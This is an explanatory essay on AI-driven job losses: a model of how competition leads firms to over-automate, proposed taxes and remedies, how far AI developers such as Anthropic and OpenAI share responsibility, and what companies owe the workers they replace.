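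Suppose an industry has ten companies. A worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 70, so automating the job saves 30. The displaced worker makes up 20 of her lost income through other work or benefits. She would have spent three-quarters of the remaining 80 in this industry, so the ten companies lose 60 in sales between them, or 6 each.

The company that automates the job saves 30 and loses 6, so it gains 24. The other nine lose 54 between them, so the ten companies together are 30 worse off, and the worker has lost income too. The table shows how one company's profit changes if each company has one job it could automate.

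| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps its worker | 0 | −54 |
| This company automates | +24 | −30 |

Automating leaves the company 24 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each ends up 30 worse off than if none had. The executives can foresee this and still have no financial reason not to automate.

Suppose automating a job saves a company s and reduces the industry's sales by ℓ, with the loss split equally among N companies. The company that automates gains s − ℓ/N, while the industry as a whole gains s − ℓ. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N), is the externality, or the cost to the other companies. With ten companies, a saving of 30 and lost sales of 60, the externality is 54. Charging the company 54 per automated job would turn its gain of 24 into a loss of 30, equal to the combined loss of all ten companies without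 the charge.

A charge of 25 would also stop this company from automating, but a charge of 54 leads to the right decision on other jobs too. If AI saved 50 on a job, the ten companies would together lose 10 from automating it, but a company charged 25 would still gain 19. If AI saved 70, the ten companies would together gain 10, and a company charged 54 would rightly go ahead.

The full model adds the cost of fitting AI into a company, which rises as the company automates more jobs. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative numbers, companies in a very competitive industry automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly, so the model supports less automation rather than none.

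The basic model supports only part of the competition excuse. An executive who chooses not to automate gives up profit and cannot stop other companies from automating. But in the example, her choice makes a difference whatever the others do, because one worker keeps their wage and the ten companies together are 30 better off. The model also does not show that this choice would ruin her company, since a company that keeps its workers loses no customers to those that automate.

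In one extension, AI produces more than the worker it replaces, so companies that automate can take sales from those that don't. This strengthens the pressure to automate. But if every company automates, none gains market share, and a charge of 54 is no longer enough to correct the incentive.

### What the example leaves out

The example counts only money and leaves out changes in what money can buy. If AI makes insurance cheaper, everyone who buys it gains, including displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates this gain when AI raises output.

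New jobs can reverse the result. If the displaced worker replaced 60 of her lost 100 instead of 20, the industry would lose only 30 in sales, equal to the saving. If she replaced more than 60, automating the job would benefit the ten companies as a group. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

The example also has no foreign rivals. An overseas company that did not pay the charge could undercut the ten and take their customers.

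It is doubtful that the simplifications in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model make the problem look smaller than it is, as they claim. The model treats the 70 that a company pays for AI as lost to the industry's sales, although AI suppliers' staff and owners also spend money. It also leaves out a central bank, which could respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. And few industries sell their own workers close to three-quarters of what those workers buy, so the numbers make more sense for a whole economy than for insurance.

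The trap would show up as falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs, and there is little sign of that so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say that displacement has not reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. Block's rising profits are consistent with their model, which predicts that a company gains by automating while others hold back.

### Which remedies work in the model?

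The paper compares six remedies. "Out of six popular policy fixes, we find that five of them fail," Tsoukalas told HCAMag in *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*. "Fail" is a little harsh, because two of the five help.

Retraining helps if displaced workers find better jobs and keep spending. Sharing profits with workers also helps a little, because some of the saving comes back as sales. In the example, sharing half of all profits would cut the gain from automating a job from 24 to about 22, before the company pays out the workers' share.

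A tax on profits does not change the decision. A 25 percent tax reduces the gain from 24 to 18, which is still a gain. A universal basic income supports people who lose their jobs but leaves the company's gain at 24.

The companies could agree to hold back, but each would still gain 24 by secretly breaking the agreement. Competition law might also forbid such an agreement.

The remaining remedy is the charge on each automated job, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only this tax fully corrects the incentive. But compulsory severance has some of the same effect, because the company pays it for each job and the worker spends part of it. In the example, severance of about 26 would be enough to stop the company from automating. Unlike the tax, severance would not correct the incentive for every job, but the money would go directly to the worker who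 lost her income.

### Proposals to tax automation

US politicians have proposed several taxes on AI, but they differ from the one in the model. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar, 2026) presents the bill as protection against mass unemployment caused by AI. The tax would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

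In September Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. His announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), says the act would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) also reports proposals to tax the energy that data centres use.

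A token tax would fall on AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. A hospital whose nurses use AI all day could pay more than an insurer that replaces its clerks with a small, efficient program. An energy tax is even less connected to job losses. Both taxes may be good ways to raise money, but they would discourage layoffs only crudely.

Senator Ron Wyden's bill would help workers without taxing automation. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). In the model, this would reduce the harm from each layoff by replacing more of the lost income.

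A tax on each automated job would fit the model better, but those jobs would be hard to count. Tolland, the invented insurer, could defend counts ranging from 120 to 620 jobs lost to AI. At $20,000 a job, it would owe between $2.4 million and $12.4 million. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of what companies buy. But a new insurer that used AI from the start would have replaced none of its own workers, so it might pay nothing while taking customers from Tolland.

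Such a tax could also slow productivity growth and, with it, wage growth. Choi and Connell (2026) find in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that a fixed tax designed for a world where AI mainly replaces workers does great harm if AI turns out mainly to make them more productive. They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. This avoids guessing AI's effects in advance, but wages also fall for other reasons, such as a jump in energy prices, and the tax could then penalise companies for a fall that AI did not cause.

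Companies might also move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges like those some governments use for carbon. Such charges would be harder to apply to services, because customs officers can't inspect an insurance claim processed by software overseas the way they can inspect a shipment of steel.

So little displacement has been measured that these objections are enough to rule out a large per-job tax for now. Governments could still prepare by improving their data on automation and deciding what evidence would justify a tax.

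### Must an executive support rules for everyone?

An executive who blames competition implies that she would have acted better if her rivals had been under the same constraint, and a law binding them all would impose it. According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath therefore accepts the excuse in *'But Everyone Else is Doing It'* only from companies that have lobbied for rules that would have prevented the wrongdoing. Lobbying usually costs too little to put a company at a disadvantage, so competition does not excuse a failure to lobby.

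Suppose Tolland's chief executive says competitors left her no time to test the software before dismissing people. Her state then considers a law that would require every insurer to run such a test. If she opposes the law, or lets her trade association oppose it, her claim that competition stopped her is hard to believe. She could reasonably object to a badly written bill, but she should then say publicly what rule she would accept.

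An executive who cites competition as an excuse for job cuts does not have to support every proposal that might save jobs. If she thinks a token tax would do more harm than good, she has no duty to campaign for it. An executive who defends her cuts as right in themselves isn't asking for an excuse, so she doesn't need to support rules against them. But she then has to defend the cuts on their merits and can't use her competitors' behaviour to justify them.

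Large companies sometimes lobby for regulations that keep out smaller competitors, and a costly testing requirement could have that effect. Tolland's chief executive should therefore make her case in public, where workers and smaller insurers can challenge it.

Supporting a future law does not excuse her from doing what she can afford to do now. Silver and Garofalo think one-off costs seldom create a real competitive disadvantage. Competition is therefore a poor reason for a company as profitable as Brackley to refuse decent severance, and it does not justify lying about why people lost their jobs.

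## Are the heads of AI companies responsible for job losses at their customers?

Suppose Merrow, an invented AI developer, sold Tolland's chief executive the software that took over some of her claims handlers' work. Merrow's chief executive has never met anyone at Tolland and learned about the 1,000 job cuts from the news. He made money from the sale and could have guessed what Tolland might do with the software, but he did not dismiss anyone.

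### Why developers might not be responsible

His obvious defence is that the customer decides whether to cut jobs. Tolland could have kept all its claims handlers and used the software to settle claims faster. Companies that use AI also make their own rules about when to prefer it to people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article about AI and white-collar jobs, discloses that the news site's managers must explain why AI won't do a job before they get approval to fill it.

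The model that reads Tolland's claims might also help a nurse write up her notes or a small charity apply for grants. A developer that refused to sell to anyone who might cut jobs would have to turn away almost every employer, including those that would have used AI to do more work with the same staff.

People seldom blame the makers of earlier machines for job losses, but some workers did at the time. Lift manufacturers did not compensate the lift operators whom push-button controls replaced, and few people think they should have. In the 1760s, however, spinners in Lancashire who feared for their work broke into the home of James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, and destroyed his machines, though they may have been wrong to blame him.

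Developers can add that they are blamed for job cuts that have nothing to do with them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman sells AI and so has an interest in saying this, but it is true of some job cuts, including the 300 that Tolland made because it had hired too many people.

### Why they might share responsibility

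Developers cannot claim that the job losses surprised them. Their executives have predicted such losses in public, and their researchers measure how close the models are to doing people's jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in 2025, compares AI models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations.

AI developers also set out to sell systems that do people's work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company is trying to build, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This goal is much broader than replacing one kind of labour, as a tractor does. The charter does not say that employers should dismiss anyone, and in it OpenAI promises to use the technology for everyone's benefit. But a company with this goal can hardly describe job losses as an accidental misuse of its product.

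Merrow, which sells the software, also profits. Of the 200 Tolland jobs that software took over, 120 would otherwise have survived. If those 120 jobs cost $70,000 each a year, or $8.4 million in total, and Merrow charges $1.2 million a year, Merrow would get one-seventh of the saving and Tolland would keep the rest. If responsibility were proportional to financial gain, Tolland would bear most of it. But Merrow may have 2,000 customers like Tolland, so its total gain could exceed that of any one customer.

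A developer that sells to many companies can also see changes that a single customer may miss. The chief executive of Sturt, the accounting firm that stopped hiring graduates, may not know that forty-nine other firms have done the same. A developer that sells to all fifty can see routine accounting work moving to its models across the profession. This gives it reason to ask the firms about their hiring, which it cannot see itself.

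Unlike a loom maker, who had little control over a loom after selling it, most AI developers run their models themselves, update them often and can cut off customers who break their rules. They already forbid some uses, such as building weapons. A rule against replacing staff would be much harder to enforce, and a customer who disliked it could buy from a competitor. But Merrow can decide what its salespeople may promise and whether to publish its software's error rate without inspecting Tolland's payroll.

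### When a sale becomes complicity

Philosophers call contributing to someone else's wrong "complicity". In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss aid agencies that ran camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994. Some of the people the agencies fed had taken part in the genocide and were using the camps to regroup. The agencies did not share that aim, but they knew their food was helping.

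Lepora and Goodin think a contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acted, and how much the contribution mattered. They roughly multiply these factors, so a contributor who could not have known what was happening deserves no blame, however bad the result. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame but isn't necessary for complicity. A contribution matters more if the wrong could not easily have happened without it, if few other decisions came between the contribution and the wrong, and if the contributor could not undo it.

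Complicity requires somebody else to have done wrong. If Tolland tested the software, considered alternatives and treated its staff fairly, Merrow may have helped to harm the claims handlers but was not complicit in wronging them. Merrow's share of the responsibility also differs between the groups of jobs that Tolland cut.

| Why Tolland cut the jobs | Jobs | What would make Merrow complicit |
|---|---|---|
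| It hired too many people during the pandemic | 300 | Almost nothing, unless Merrow helped Tolland blame AI |
| It wanted cash for AI contracts | 250 | Pressing Tolland to pay for the contract by cutting staff carelessly |
| Software took over routine claims | 200 | Knowing that Tolland was using the software to select older staff for dismissal |
| It expects software to take over next year | 250 | Promising abilities that Merrow had reason to doubt |

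Merrow's conduct could matter most for the 250 jobs that Tolland cut because of a forecast. If Merrow's salespeople told Tolland's chief executive that next year's model would handle complicated claims, and Merrow's own tests suggested otherwise, Merrow gave her the reason for the dismissals as well as the tool. She would still be at fault for not checking, but Merrow's chief executive would share the blame if he knew about the promise or had encouraged his staff to make others like it.

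A developer that sells honestly to careful customers is not complicit in wrongdoing. It may still have the kind of responsibility Iris Marion Young described, which does not require blame. If graduates across a profession can no longer get their first job, a developer that profits from the change has the money and influence to help fix the problem.

### How 272 experts divided the responsibility

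*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds, so that they can reconsider. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

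The experts considered 24 risks, including the risk that AI would increase inequality and worsen employment, for example by automating jobs. They rated how responsible each kind of organisation or person was for addressing a risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They rated only the risks they knew about, and 66 claimed expertise in the one about inequality and employment.

The researchers used "responsible" to mean three things at once. The team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists them as obligation (how far someone should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether they have the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much they contribute to the harm). Each expert gave a single rating for all three. A 5 could therefore mean that a developer causes most of the harm, or only that it is rich and skilled enough to reduce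 it, so a high rating does not necessarily mean that the developer deserves blame.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high on most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI but don't use it scored 2 or 3 on most, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. Deployers' ratings generally fell in between.

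The researchers attribute developers' high ratings to the companies' ability to prevent harm within the model, for example by blocking requests for help with a cyberattack. No such filter can stop a customer from cutting jobs, so the ratings do not show that experts mainly hold developers responsible for layoffs. Saeri and colleagues include inequality and unemployment among the risks that safeguards inside a model cannot resolve, and assign such problems to competition policy, labour protections and other public rules.

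None of the five published comments on this risk holds model developers chiefly responsible either. One expert wrote that lost jobs are "the responsibility of the adopter who is using the innovation", and compared chatbot makers to solar-panel makers, whom nobody expects to look after coal miners. Another put much of the responsibility on cloud companies, which had favoured large existing customers over small start-ups when computing power was scarce.

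The solar-panel comparison is only partly convincing. A solar company takes customers from a coal mine through ordinary competition, whereas a company that sells chatbots to call centres may tell them how many workers they could dismiss.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded this study on the same terms as the team's later study of 200 large companies. Here the main finding does suit the bank, which deploys AI, because it puts more of the responsibility on developers.

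In the later study, Saeri and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with companies' public statements. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. By comparison, the head of Anthropic has been unusually open about acknowledging risks.

### What Dario Amodei has said and promised

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He said the producers of AI had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. His forecast runs until 2030 and could still prove correct, but nothing close to it has happened yet.

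He also suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models and redistribute it. He pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars, which is hard to believe because raising $1 trillion a year at 3 percent would require about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the size of the US economy.

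Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* described what companies could do themselves. He wrote that customers can use AI either to save money by doing the same work with fewer people or to do more with the people they have. He thought Anthropic might be able to steer some customers towards the second use, but accepted that any competitive AI company would have to serve both. He encouraged employers to move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. He also said that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but did not say that any of it would go to displaced workers.

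His tone had softened by June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and put more emphasis on new kinds of work, but he still saw "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses. He was also more confident about Anthropic's conduct. In January the company was considering how to steer customers away from cutting costs, but in June he wrote that it always did as much as it could to help them find new sources of revenue.

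Outsiders have no good way to check that claim. Anthropic could help them do so by disclosing how many of its large customers reduced their staff after buying its models, or whether its salespeople earn more when a customer cuts its payroll.

Amodei went further in public over the following months. In September he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and called for it to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), though that criticism was not specifically about jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported that he said in early December that employment risks might constrain how fast the United States deploys AI. In the Chinese version, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), he says that deployment may need to slow down because of those risks. The EconoTimes wording could be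 merely a prediction, while the Chinese wording sounds like a recommendation that would apply to Anthropic too.

Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Anthropic's CEO would support halting the development of the most advanced AI only if the halt were global, included China and could be verified. That is reasonable for a general pause, but slowing deployment to protect jobs does not require one. Anthropic could delay a single product, such as one for claims handling, while continuing its research. It would lose some sales to competitors, but China's progress has little effect on how quickly a US insurer replaces its clerks.

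Anthropic's most useful contribution so far is probably information. Since early 2025 it has published an Economic Index of how people use its model Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on data of this kind when they found that young workers' job losses are concentrated where AI does tasks outright. It has also given small grants to researchers who study AI's economic effects. The June essay promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals without naming a sum. It is unclear whether the money would help displaced workers or pay for a campaign to enact the proposals.

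### What Sam Altman and OpenAI have said and promised

Altman proposed a way to share AI's gains in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, well before ChatGPT existed. He predicted that AI would lower the price of many kinds of labour and leave most people worse off unless public policy changed. He suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and taxing private land at the same rate. The proceeds would go to every adult citizen.

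Altman's plan would cost an AI developer far more than Amodei's tax. A company worth $500 billion with revenue of $50 billion would pay $12.5 billion in shares each year under the plan, compared with $1.5 billion under a 3 percent tax on revenue.

Altman has since sounded more relaxed about jobs. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable, and that he did not fear people would run out of things to do. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected the world to get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. The lamplighter comparison is true of society over a century, but gains over that period are less comfort to a worker who has just lost his job at fifty.

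In September 2025 OpenAI also announced a platform to match employers with workers who have AI skills, and said it would certify 10 million Americans in those skills by 2030. The number of people who find jobs through the scheme would be a better measure of its success than the number certified, since a certificate has little value if employers are not hiring. The scheme also benefits OpenAI by training people to use its products, even if the training does not help them.

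In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose proposals included a public wealth fund, trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut, and possible taxes on automated labour. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people developing such ideas. Its charitable foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in 2025, committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's dangers. The foundation later added jobs and economic impact to its priorities.

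Altman also helped fund one of the largest US trials of a guaranteed income, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. It produced useful evidence about cash payments, including that recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group. But the participants had not lost their jobs to AI, and the results do not show who should pay for a national scheme.

### A leader who rejects the forecasts

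Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang expects AI to change everyone's job and eliminate some, but thinks companies that become more productive usually hire more people. In his view, higher productivity leads to overall job losses only if the world runs out of new ideas.

Firm-level evidence gives Huang some support. Kharazian and colleagues found that the heaviest spenders on AI grew faster than similar firms, though most were small companies that were already growing. Huang's argument is also about total employment, which can rise while particular people lose their jobs. For example, a claims handler in Ohio who loses her job does not benefit from a new engineering job in California if she cannot do it.

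If Huang sincerely believes that AI will create more work than it destroys, he has less reason than Amodei to expect harm from his sales. That could lower his share of the blame, but only if he has looked at the evidence fairly. Nvidia earns more when companies buy more AI, so he has a strong motive to believe this. Altman has a similar motive for his optimism about the long run.

### Does a warning discharge the duty?

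A warning helps when the people who hear it can act on it. A worker who learns that her job is at risk can save money, retrain or avoid a large mortgage. But she can't make her employer keep her, and if every entry-level office job is at risk, she may not know what to retrain for. Governments can do more with a warning, which is why Amodei addresses much of his to them.

A warning also does not excuse someone who could have reduced the harm. A manufacturer who labels a heater "may catch fire" still has to fit a cheap part that would prevent the fire. If Merrow's chief executive warns the public about layoffs while his salespeople exaggerate what the software can do, he is still at fault for the exaggeration.

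On Lepora and Goodin's account, a contributor who knows about the harm deserves more blame than one who does not. Speaking publicly did not add to Amodei's blame on this account, because he would have had the same knowledge if he had kept quiet. It made his knowledge easier to prove, so he cannot plead ignorance, but his honesty is to his credit and gave other people a chance to prepare.

The accusation that such warnings are marketing has some merit. An announcement that AI could do half of all entry-level office work alarms the workers, but it also attracts their employers. Axios noted that Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting what his products could do. He knew that critics accused him of hype, and replied that they should ask themselves what would happen if the warnings were right. His reply is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it does not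 refute the accusation, because a correct warning can still help sell his products.

His support for taxes on his own company is better evidence that he is sincere. That evidence would be even stronger if Anthropic lobbied for a specific tax, because supporting a tax that nobody is about to pass doesn't put the company's money at risk.

Warnings about job losses can also contribute to them, since many executives have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. If a chief executive dismisses 250 people because the head of a leading AI company said their work would soon disappear, the forecast has helped cause those job losses before any software has. Amodei and Altman could reduce this risk by saying which tasks their models still do badly whenever they predict job losses, and by telling customers plainly not to dismiss people because of a forecast.

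### Who pays when developers call on the government?

Developers have good reasons to ask governments to act. No single company can support everyone AI displaces, and it would be odd to make Anthropic compensate a worker replaced by a competitor's model. Governments, unlike the heads of AI companies, also have the authority to decide how fast a whole economy should change.

But such a request can also shift the cost to taxpayers. The June essay supports wage insurance, which would pay people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If a claims handler earning $70,000 had to take a job at $50,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, she would receive $10,000 a year. If general taxation funded the insurance, neither Tolland nor Merrow would pay a special share of the cost, and the claims handler would pay part of it through her own taxes.

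Amodei names taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to fund long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He does not say who should fund the earlier measures, which are wage insurance and tax breaks to discourage layoffs. He argues that society should accept their costs because AI's productivity gains will probably offset them. Even if they do, the gains could go mainly to AI companies and their customers while everyone shares the costs.

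Amodei takes a different approach to electricity. In the same essay, he says AI companies should absorb the increases in power prices that their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has pledged to do so. An identical pledge for job losses would be hard to make, because a lost job is much harder to trace to a model than a higher electricity bill is to a data centre. Anthropic could still commit a fixed share of its revenue to displaced workers without tracing each job.

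The essay also recommends giving the government power to block the most advanced models, but only if tests find unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or AI that speeds up AI research. The government could not use this power to block a model because it threatened millions of jobs. There is a fair case for leaving jobs out, since officials would struggle to predict a model's effect on employment and could block useful technology. But without such a power, the essay's proposals on jobs rely on incentives and public money rather than binding rules.

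Developers may also influence the rules that governments write. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI safety researchers to put the future of work first, recommends involving a broad range of people in AI policy so that the industry does not capture it. Saeri and colleagues are similarly concerned that competing developers may be tempted to press governments for weaker rules. Their experts gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments, and this pressure could lead both to fail to meet it.

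A claims handler whom Tolland dismissed has no way to question Merrow, because she was never its employee, customer or shareholder. Legislators can question developers on her behalf. They could ask Amodei how much Anthropic has spent on displaced workers and which products he would delay to protect jobs. They could ask Altman whether OpenAI would support the tax he proposed in 2021 now that it would have to pay.

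## What does a company owe the workers it replaces?

Suppose Tolland dismisses Ferris, a claims handler who has worked there for 15 years, because Merrow's software can now do his job. In the United States, Tolland may owe him 60 days' notice, his final wages and any severance his contract promises, though most contracts promise none. Tolland can choose to give him more, but business theorists have long disagreed about whether it should, partly because they disagree about whose money it would be spending.

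### Friedman and the shareholders' money

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible while respecting the law and "ethical custom". Executives who spend company money on a social cause are spending other people's money, which comes from shareholders through lower profits or from customers through higher prices. The executives are in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected them to do either. He also doubted that they would spend it well, because running a company does not make anyone an expert on social problems.

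One of Friedman's examples is an executive who hires long-term unemployed people instead of better-qualified applicants in order to reduce poverty. Keeping Ferris after software can do his job more cheaply would be similar. On this view, Tolland may dismiss him and owes him only what the law, his contract and custom require. It may pay him more if that helps the company, for example by reassuring potential recruits. Executives may also use their own money to help dismissed staff. Lying to Ferris about why he lost his job is harder to defend, since Friedman limits the pursuit of profit to competition "without deception or fraud".

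The argument assumes that the money belongs to shareholders until someone gives it away. If Tolland already owes Ferris something, paying him is no more a tax on shareholders than paying a supplier. Friedman therefore needs to explain what companies owe their workers, and "ethical custom" is too vague to do that. If most insurers gave dismissed staff a month's pay for each year of service, custom might require Tolland to do the same.

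### Stakeholders and market failures

In *Strategic Management* (1984), the philosopher Edward Freeman defined a company's stakeholders as everyone who can affect its success or is affected by it. In a later essay with William Evan, he argued that managers should run a company for all its stakeholders, who should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. On this view, Tolland would have to involve its claims handlers before committing to the software and look for a plan that served both sides, such as moving experienced handlers to complicated claims.

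*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* asks whether workers' stake in a company shrinks as the company needs them less, or whether the board's duty to treat them well grows. Under Freeman's definition, Ferris's stake does not shrink just because he has become less useful, since losing his job affects him more than almost anything else Tolland could do.

But Freeman's theory doesn't specify how much of its savings Tolland should give up for Ferris's sake. The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that there is no clear standard for judging managers who must serve everyone. An executive could defend a mass layoff as good for customers and a refusal to automate as good for staff. This is a serious problem for holding executives accountable, though a company could reduce it by committing in advance to specific terms, such as minimum severance pay.

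Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually leads them to use resources efficiently. He concludes that companies should not profit from market failures, where competition doesn't have that effect, such as when a factory pollutes a river for free or a seller hides a defect.

Losing a job to a cheaper machine is not normally a market failure, so under Heath's test Tolland could replace Ferris. It would be different if Tolland had persuaded him to move across the country for a job it secretly planned to automate. After dismissing him, Tolland also shouldn't use a non-compete clause to stop him from working for a rival. And if layoffs reduce other companies' sales, as they do in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the lost sales might count as a market failure too.

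But efficiency does not depend on who gains. If Tolland saves $200,000 by replacing Ferris and Ferris loses $126,000, the change could be efficient even if he receives nothing. Heath leaves most redistribution to the state, which can tax companies and support the unemployed. This is reasonable where unemployment insurance is generous, but it is much harder on Ferris where benefits are low and end after six months.

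### Contracts at will and the right to a hearing

Others base their answer on the employment contract. Richard Epstein (1984), in *In Defense of the Contract at Will*, defends the US rule of at-will employment. He judges the contract by its benefits when the two sides made it, rather than after a dispute arose, and concludes that the rule is fair and makes people better off overall. On this view, if Ferris accepted the job on those terms, Tolland owes him only what they provide.

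Ian Maitland, another defender of at-will employment, argues that workers who want more protection can accept lower pay in return. According to the lecture notes *Patricia Werhane, The Right of Due Process*, he thinks that young workers with skills in demand might sensibly prefer the higher pay, and that a law guaranteeing protection would deny them that choice.

EPI's *Power in the employment relationship* rejects the idea that workers and employers have equal bargaining power. AI also creates a problem of timing. When Ferris joined Tolland 15 years ago, neither side could have put a price on the risk that software would take over his job. Once the risk became obvious, he was free to ask for a severance clause, but by then Tolland could see that it might soon need fewer claims handlers, so he had little to bargain with.

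Tara Radin and Patricia Werhane argue that employers owe workers more than the contract says. Their paper *Employment-at-will, employee rights, and future directions for employment* (2003) draws on John Locke's theory of basic rights to defend a set of employee rights that includes due process. In practice, due process means that a worker can get an explanation for a dismissal and appeal to someone impartial. Werhane thinks employers should accept this check because they can usually do far more harm to a worker than the worker can do to them.

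*The Ethics of Employment-at-Will* (Bhargava and Young, 2022) quotes a 2004 passage in which Werhane, Radin and Bowie compare dismissing a person with getting rid of a robot. They argue that nobody owes a robot an explanation, because it "is not a rational being", but that people can understand reasons and deserve to hear them. On this view, Tolland should tell Ferris what the software does and let him challenge the decision, perhaps by showing that the software can't handle some of his cases.

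A hearing is most useful when an employer accuses someone of poor work, because the worker may be able to disprove the accusation. Tolland isn't accusing Ferris of anything. If the software can do his job, a fair hearing could still end in his dismissal, and due process by itself would not entitle him to any money.

Bhargava and Young point out that defenders of at-will employment are often discussing what the law should allow, while many critics are discussing how employers should behave. It could be wrong for Tolland to dismiss Ferris without an explanation even if the law should permit it, just as most lies are wrong but legal. Bhargava and Young also conclude that employers' ethical duties are probably more demanding under at-will law than in countries that require a good reason for dismissal.

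They think at-will employment suits economies in which workers change jobs easily, while stricter rules suit those that depend on workers developing skills specific to a company or industry. Ferris has such skills, since he has spent 15 years learning Tolland's policies and systems.

### Promises that nobody wrote down

Workers need a reason to learn skills that only one employer values. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, suggest that companies provide it through implicit contracts, which both sides rely on but no court enforces. Young workers may accept less pay than their work is worth because they expect the company to make up the difference later. Once they are older and paid more than they currently produce, the company can profit by dismissing them.

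Suppose Tolland paid Ferris $5,000 a year less than his work was worth for 15 years, and both understood that it would make up the difference with higher pay later in his career. If Tolland dismisses him now, it keeps $75,000 of his money, before interest. Returning that money would be repayment rather than charity, and even Friedman would have trouble calling it a tax on shareholders, since they have already benefited from Ferris's underpaid work.

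Companies often keep their promises to workers because they want a good reputation with future recruits. But a company that expects software to do those recruits' work needs that reputation less. AI could therefore weaken this incentive while making it more profitable to break a promise.

Shleifer and Summers wrote about hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control against the managers' wishes. They thought companies appointed managers whom workers could trust, and that a buyer who replaced those managers could break promises the old managers would have kept. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether a takeover benefits society. Labour costs at a typical company are far larger than its profits. In their example, a firm spends $70 on wages and makes $10 in profit, so a 5 percent wage cut would raise profit by 35 percent even if the firm became no more efficient. A jump in the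 share price after an AI layoff could likewise come partly from workers' losses.

Their main example is Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. They estimate that cuts to union members' pay were worth about $600 million to him, after subtracting the shares and profit-sharing the workers received. That was at least one and a half times the premium he paid for the company. But they admit TWA does not fit their theory well, because regulation had shaped its wages, and relations between managers and workers were already bad.

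In comments published with the chapter, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Oliver Williamson suggested instead that managers may have overpaid workers to avoid conflict, in which case cutting pay breaks no promise. This weakens Ferris's claim too, because a high salary does not prove that Tolland owes him for past work. He would have a better case if Tolland had paid junior staff less than competitors did, or if managers had told him that loyalty would pay off later. A colleague who joined last year would have almost no claim of this kind, and a graduate whom Tolland never hired would have none.

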